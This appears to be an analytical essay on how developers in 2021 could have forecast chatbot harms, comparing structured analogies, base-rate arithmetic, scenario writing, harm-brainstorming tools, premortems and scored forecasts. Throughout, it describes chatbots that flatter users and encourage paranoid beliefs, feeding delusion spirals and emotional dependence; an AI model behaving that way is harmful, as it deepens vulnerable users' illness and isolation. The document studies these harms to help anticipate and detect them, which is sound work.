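In December 2021, before ChatGPT was released, a forecaster could read Microsoft's papers on XiaoIce, look up how often people become psychotic, or pay a hundred strangers to imagine life with a chatbot. Methods for using such information already existed. Almost any method seems to work in hindsight, so a fair test also has to count the harms it would have wrongly predicted.

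### Start from similar cases

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one that their outcomes can guide a forecast. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, retell how the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and a small team in Israel were designing a school course. Each member expected to finish a proposal within 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked an experienced colleague how similar projects had gone. The colleague recalled that about 40% of the teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. The project took eight years. The colleague already knew about these earlier projects but had not used them to make the estimate, much as Bender and colleagues had the XiaoIce paper in their bibliography but did not use it to forecast.

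Relying on one similar case is risky. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Maine, it cited the British port of Milford Haven, which had not been operating long enough to show it was safe. A supertanker later ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

Green and Armstrong's remedy is a procedure called structured analogies. An administrator writes a neutral description of the new situation and recruits at least five experts. Each expert lists as many similar cases as possible, rates how similar each one is, and says which outcome it points to. The administrator then derives the forecast using a rule, such as taking the outcome of the case the expert rated most similar. The procedure uses a rule for this step because people are often better at supplying information than at combining it.

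*Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) tested the procedure on eight real conflicts, including a pay dispute and a hostile takeover. Experts using unaided judgment chose the right outcome 32% of the time, compared with 28% for guessing. Experts using structured analogies were right 46% of the time, and those who thought of at least two analogous cases and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time. Discussing the problem with others did not improve accuracy.

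The improvement is substantial, but the method was still wrong more often than right. The researchers did not assign experts to methods at random, and they counted experts who could not think of a similar case as unaided. Every expert chose from a short list of possible outcomes, whereas a forecaster of harm has to come up with the list.

Suppose an administrator in December 2021 had described a free chatbot, trained on people's approval, that 100 million people could use at any hour. The similarity ratings here are invented, but the facts were public.

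| Similar case | Similarity (0–10) | What a forecaster could have known |
|---|---|---|
| XiaoIce | 8 | Very long conversations; its makers feared addiction |
| Replika | 8 | Many grateful users, some afraid of losing access |
| Social media | 5 | Compulsive use, disputed effects on well-being, political manipulation |
| Predictive keyboards | 5 | Slightly more predictable writing |
| Voice assistants | 4 | Mostly routine requests, little sign of attachment |

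These ratings give a forecast that some users will become dependent. An expert who thought voice assistants were the closest case would have forecast almost no harm, and voice assistants were the chatbots Weidinger and colleagues mostly had in mind.

The evidence on social media was mixed. In 2018 the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks. They felt slightly better and used Facebook less afterwards. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' well-being. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published internal Facebook research in which 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. A careful forecaster would have expected chatbots to have a small average effect and to do much greater harm to a minority,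 which is roughly what studies later found.

Predictive keyboards would have suggested homogenized writing, but only to an expert who knew the research on them. Nothing in the table would have suggested delusion spirals. A psychiatrist might have added shared delusions to it, but only if the forecasters had consulted one.

The method would also have produced at least one large false alarm. Social media had become known for political manipulation as well as compulsive use, so anyone who used it as a guide would probably have predicted that AI propaganda would change elections, which did not happen in the way people feared.

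### Multiply a rate by the number of users

Some harm can be estimated with one multiplication:

$$\text{expected cases per year} = \text{users} \times \text{yearly rate}$$

In 2019 Hannah Jongsma and colleagues pooled studies from many countries and estimated that 26.6 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. A forecaster in 2021 could reasonably have assumed that a chatbot would have 100 million users, since XiaoIce already had several times as many registered accounts. At that rate, 26,600 users a year, or about 510 a week, would become psychotic for the first time.

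The calculation counts people who would have fallen ill even without chatbots, because its rate comes from people who mostly had no chatbot. The same multiplication gives roughly 240,000 heart attacks a year among 100 million Americans, which nobody attributes to chatbots.

The number is useful because it shows how many people in a fragile state will use the chatbot. To estimate the harm, the forecaster also needs the share of these people who tell the chatbot about their strange new beliefs, and the share of those whose beliefs it encourages. If both shares are guesses, the estimate varies widely. If 10% confide in the chatbot and it encourages half of them, it would make about 1,330 people worse each year, but if 1% confide and it encourages a tenth of them, the figure would be about 27.

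Even the low figure would have justified testing what the chatbot tells such a person. In July 2021, Dinan and colleagues described chatbots that go along with harmful statements, which gave forecasters a reason to suspect encouragement. No similar account linked chatbots to heart attacks. Multiplication alone would raise a false alarm for every common illness, but requiring a plausible cause as well would leave few.

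This method can't settle whether chatbots cause psychosis. If they raised the rate by 10%, there would be 2,660 extra cases a year among 100 million users. But the margin of error on Jongsma's estimate runs from 22.0 to 31.7 per 100,000, so the expected number could be between 22,000 and 31,700 without any effect from chatbots. An increase of 2,660 would be too small to detect given that uncertainty. Users are also younger than the general population, which makes the expected number even harder to estimate.

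### Write a story

Kokotajlo's August 2021 scenario included a passage on how chatbots would come to describe their own feelings and wishes. He told Collier that nobody had raised the subject at the time, and that "I only thought to ask the question once I had written this scenario". Someone writing a scenario that covers 2026 has to decide what people and chatbots will talk about, which isn't necessary when only estimating the date of a breakthrough.

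Kokotajlo also said that writing out a possibility can reveal whether it makes sense, because the writer may find that each step is plausible or that the plot has holes they can't fix. He recommends stories as a complement to ordinary forecasts, since a long story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole story has about an 11% chance of being right.

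His false alarms included propaganda and, less seriously, video games. He had expected AI assistants to play games with people, not realizing that processing the images would cost a lot and earn little. He told Collier that he should have done more "napkin math" about the business side. Multiplying costs by the number of users might have led him to drop the games from his story. He might also have included a sick user if he had multiplied rates of illness by the number of users.

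Story writing doesn't require an expert. Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024), in *My Future with My Chatbot*, asked Americans to write a believable short story, with a setting, characters and a plot, about the effects of personal chatbots. The researchers discarded 15 of the 135 entries as off topic and another 14 because the writers did not dispute that they had used AI. Of the remaining 106 stories, 47 described something good happening to a person and 40 described something bad.

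Several of the stories with bad outcomes are about emotional dependence. Their characters get lost in conversation with a chatbot, lose control of their use and end up isolated. Characters in other stories lose their creativity or cheat in exams. But Kieslich and colleagues don't list delusion as a theme, and some participants thought chatbots would particularly help depressed people. The study took place after ChatGPT's release, and participants saw a picture of its start page, so it doesn't show what the public would have foreseen in 2021. A similar study that year could have shown participants Replika. At the same payment of $9.75 per participant, 135 stories would have cost about $1,300.

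Some of the public's predictions may also have been false alarms, though it is too early to know. One writer expected chatbots to reduce the birth rate, and another expected people to abandon religion. A developer who read the stories in 2021 would have had no way to tell which odd ideas were right.

There is little evidence about how accurate such stories are, because researchers rarely check. *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), which applied scenario writing to news, explains that the method explicitly avoids prediction and aims for plausibility. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) reviewed 59 studies and sorted them by purpose into five categories, such as learning what people value or provoking ethical reflection, but none of the categories is checking whether earlier scenarios came true.

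Ten of the 59 studies mainly tried to anticipate threats, and they tended to follow the technology in fashion, with smart homes in 2019 and virtual reality in 2022 and 2023. The four about AI threats all appeared in 2024. The method was available in 2021, but these researchers had not yet applied it to AI.

Who writes the scenarios probably matters more than the technique. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) warns that scenario analysis depends largely on what the participants know. A psychiatric nurse would probably write a different scenario about a chatbot than an engineer would.

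### Help developers imagine harm

Since 2021, researchers have built several tools to help developers think of harms before they release a product. One of them, *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023), starts with a grid. Each row is a kind of person the product affects, and each column is a way the product might misbehave. For each cell, the program writes the beginning of a short story addressed to that person, and paid participants and GPT-3 finish the story by describing a harm.

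For a chatbot, two rows and two columns of such a grid might look like this (the entries are invented):

| | Gives false information | Agrees with whatever the user believes |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Learns the wrong date for a battle | Never finds out that an essay's argument fails |
| Person becoming paranoid | Takes the wrong dose of a medicine | Grows surer that the neighbors are spying |

The last cell is a delusion spiral. GPT-3 and grids of this kind both existed in 2021, so a team could have filled in that cell then if someone had thought of the second column. Buçinca and colleagues tested systems that sort cases into two groups, such as job applicants to hire or reject. The columns in those tests were wrong decisions, and a chatbot that pleases its user has not obviously made a wrong decision.

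The tests produced 4,113 harms for five systems. Volunteers and GPT-3 together produced a more varied set than either did alone, and nine professionals who reviewed the results found harms they thought they would have missed. They also warned that the tool replaces imagining harms with reviewing them. At an assumed two minutes each, the average of 823 harms per system would take one person about 27 hours to review. Buçinca and colleagues checked whether the harms made sense for the system, but not whether they happened, so nobody knows how many were false alarms.

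While a developer writes instructions for a language model, Farsight displays news about related failures and suggests uses, affected people and harms. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *FARSIGHT*, had 42 people list the possible harms of a program that summarizes emails, then use one of three aids on a different task, and finally, without any aid, list the possible harms of a program that summarizes articles. People who had used Farsight or a simpler version of it thought of two to three more harms than before. Those who had used an existing written guide showed no improvement.

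Seven raters judged the extra harms to be no more likely or severe than the earlier ones. But they barely agreed with each other, scoring 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If specialists in responsible AI can't agree on which listed harms are likely, a longer list doesn't help a company much in deciding what to test.

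Farsight may have helped more by changing where people began when they looked for harms. At first, most participants started with what could go wrong with the program, such as a bad summary. Afterwards, more of them started with who would use it and for what. Some also considered harms that occur when a program works as intended, such as cheating on homework, a category that also includes emotional dependence.

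Other tools still start with biases in a system's data and design. In *ECHO*, for example, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2026) ask what harm each bias might cause. This approach is sensible for diagnosis and hiring, where they applied it, but it would probably have missed the harm a flattering chatbot can do to a lonely user, because a chatbot can flatter every group equally.

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, November 2026) works more like structured analogies. It ranks 2,034 past incidents by how closely they match a new product, both in their descriptions and in features such as the technology and the intended users. For an email marketing product, it found a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. In 246 comparisons with a simpler program that matched only descriptions, the judge preferred RiskLens's choices 86.2% of the time.

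The judge was GPT-4o, which had also rated the examples that RiskLens learned from. A human rater agreed with it on 86% of a sample of 50 comparisons, but both were judging relevance, and a relevant incident may never happen again. The 21 people who tried RiskLens rated their own plans more highly afterwards, but Tang and colleagues did not compare them with a group that spent the same time thinking without it.

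A tool based on past incidents would have been much weaker in 2021, when few incidents involved language models. Tools based on models have a similar limitation. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2024) found that models trained to follow instructions, including GPT-4, missed whole categories of harm that models trained on news reports identified. Training on news reports helps with harms that journalists already know about, but delusion spirals were not yet in the news.

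Teams can also do this work together. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports on ten workshops with 54 people, in which AI help improved the assessment of a companion chatbot but not of a system for allocating kidneys. Some teams used a method that needs only a sheet of paper, on which people write a trend in the middle and repeatedly ask what happens next. Starting from "everyone has a chatbot", a team in 2021 might have written "people ask it for help with emails", then "they mention what upset them", then "they tell their friends less". Nobody in the three groups had described this gradual change.

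### Assume that it has already gone wrong

In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularized in 2007, a team imagines before a launch that the project has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure. They take turns reading their reasons aloud, so that junior members can voice doubts without seeming disloyal, and the team then revises its plan.

The evidence for premortems is modest. In a 1989 study, Deborah Mitchell and colleagues found that people produced more reasons for an event when they were told to treat it as certain. In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins found that a premortem reduced people's confidence in a plan more than listing its pros and cons did. Neither result shows that the reasons people think of are the right ones.

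What a team foresees depends largely on which failure it imagines. If a team in 2021 had imagined only that its chatbot had failed, people would probably have thought of Tay, Microsoft's offensive chatbot, leaked data, or a product that nobody used. A better instruction would have been to imagine that the chatbot worked as designed, users loved it, and it ruined someone's life. That rules out attackers and malfunctions, so the team has to think about a satisfied user. This instruction is easier to write in hindsight, but a team could have tried imagining several versions of success as well as failure.

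Ten people who each gave five reasons would produce 50 possible causes. Most would be false alarms, but a team can read the list in minutes, so the false alarms would waste little time as long as the team didn't act on every one.

### Put a date and a probability on it

The methods described so far mostly produce possibilities. To find out who is good at judging them, someone has to turn each one into a question with an answer by a set date. A question for 2021 might have been "Will a coroner or court in the United States or Britain find, by the end of 2025, that a chatbot contributed to a death?" Forecasters give probabilities, update them as news arrives, and are scored when the date comes.

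A common score is the squared error, $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose there are ten questions, each about a different harm, and one of the harms occurs.

| Forecast for every harm | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 |

If one of ten possible harms happens, a forecaster who gave each a 10% chance scores best. Scoring forecasts this way treats false alarms more fairly than counting each of the nine other warnings as a mistake. An alarmist who gave each harm a 50% chance scores badly. But someone who dismissed every harm scores almost as well as the best forecaster, so it takes far more than ten questions to distinguish good judgment about rare harms from indifference.

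It is unclear whether any forecasting platform or tournament asked about psychological harm from chatbots before 2022. Prominent questions then were about AI's capabilities. For example, in a 2021 tournament that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt organized, forecasters expected the best model to solve about 13% of a set of difficult mathematics problems by June 2022, but it solved about 50%.

Later panels made a similar mistake. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts put the probability at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. AI reached that level in July 2025. A panel that underestimates AI progress will probably also underestimate how many people use AI, and therefore how many it harms.

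These questions were about capability. Good forecasters might do better on human behavior, which changes more slowly, but a platform can score only the questions that someone has written. Dated questions would therefore have helped with emotional dependence, which several researchers had already described. They would hardly have helped with delusion spirals, unless someone had first come up with the idea through a story or a grid.

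### Would it be better to catch harm early?

A company could stop trying to predict harms and instead watch for them as they begin. Many developers already discover problems this way, though not on purpose. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) cites a 2019 survey in which more than half of the machine learning practitioners who answered had discovered serious problems only after releasing a system.

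Incident databases collect such discoveries so that others can learn from them. The AI Incident Database, modeled on aviation accident records, held more than 2,000 reports on over 400 incidents by 2023. Aviation investigators usually know when an airplane has crashed, but a database of AI incidents depends mostly on someone noticing the harm, connecting it to AI and telling a journalist. It is therefore unlikely to include cases where a person slowly stops seeing friends.

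Recording failures doesn't ensure that anyone learns from them either. Feffer and colleagues list pairs of similar failures. Tay repeated hate speech in 2016, and a South Korean company's chatbot insulted gay and disabled people in 2020. The second chatbot was sold as a friend, but it counted as an incident because of its insults, so a reader of the record would have learned little about friendships with chatbots.

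Tests over long conversations check for harm directly, and DelusionEval shows that they can reveal dangers that single questions miss. They would have worked less well in 2021, because GPT-3 could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, including its own replies. A test might have found nothing and been falsely reassuring just before newer models gained the longer memory that helps a spiral build, so it would have needed repeating with each model.

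Usage data would have revealed these harms sooner. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks each spent most of their waking hours on ChatGPT at the worst point. A company could flag anyone who uses its chatbot for more than eight hours a day for three days, without reading their conversations. Suppose the rule flags 10,000 of 100 million users, and 500 of those flagged are in trouble. Then 95% of the flags are false alarms, mostly for programmers and people with deadlines. That rate would be intolerable if each flag led to a call to the police, but it is acceptable if the chatbot suggests a break and a trained person reviews a sample of the flagged cases. The rule would miss anyone who comes to harm using the chatbot for an hour a day.

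Reports from clinicians have helped detect harms from medicines. After the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects, Britain set up a system in 1964 for doctors to report suspected side effects. A similar system for chatbots would receive many reports of coincidental cases, since about 510 of every 100 million users would have a first psychotic episode each week anyway. But the reports would describe what the chatbot had told the patient, and a few dozen similar transcripts would be informative even without a reliable estimate of how often the harm occurs. Doctors would first have to ask patients about their chatbot use, as they ask about alcohol.

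Without any of this, the delay was long.

| Date | What became known | Months since December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Police arrest a Replika user at Windsor Castle | 0 |
| March 2023 | *La Libre* reports the Belgian man's suicide | 15 |
| July 2023 | The OECD's incident database records the Windsor case | 19 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI estimates how many users show signs of psychosis or mania | 46 |
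| October 2026 | Vanderbilt researchers publish a count of patients | 58 |

The delay is best counted from the Belgian report, because the arrest was not a usable signal at the time. The first estimate came 31 months after the report, and the first large clinical count came about three and a half years after it. Neither number came from a public health authority. The delay was longer for emotional dependence. Microsoft's engineers warned of addiction in 2019, and OpenAI's first estimate of heightened attachment came six years later.

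Part of this delay was unavoidable, because few people used chatbots before 2023 and rare harms take time to add up. But OpenAI could have counted hours of use from ChatGPT's first week, and it had programs that could detect excessive validation before it set up any response to what they found. It lacked a reason to look. Early detection therefore needs some forecasting, because a company has to suspect a harm before it will collect the data that would reveal it. A guess as crude as "some people may find this hard to stop" was reasonable in 2021 and would have been enough reason to start counting hours of use.
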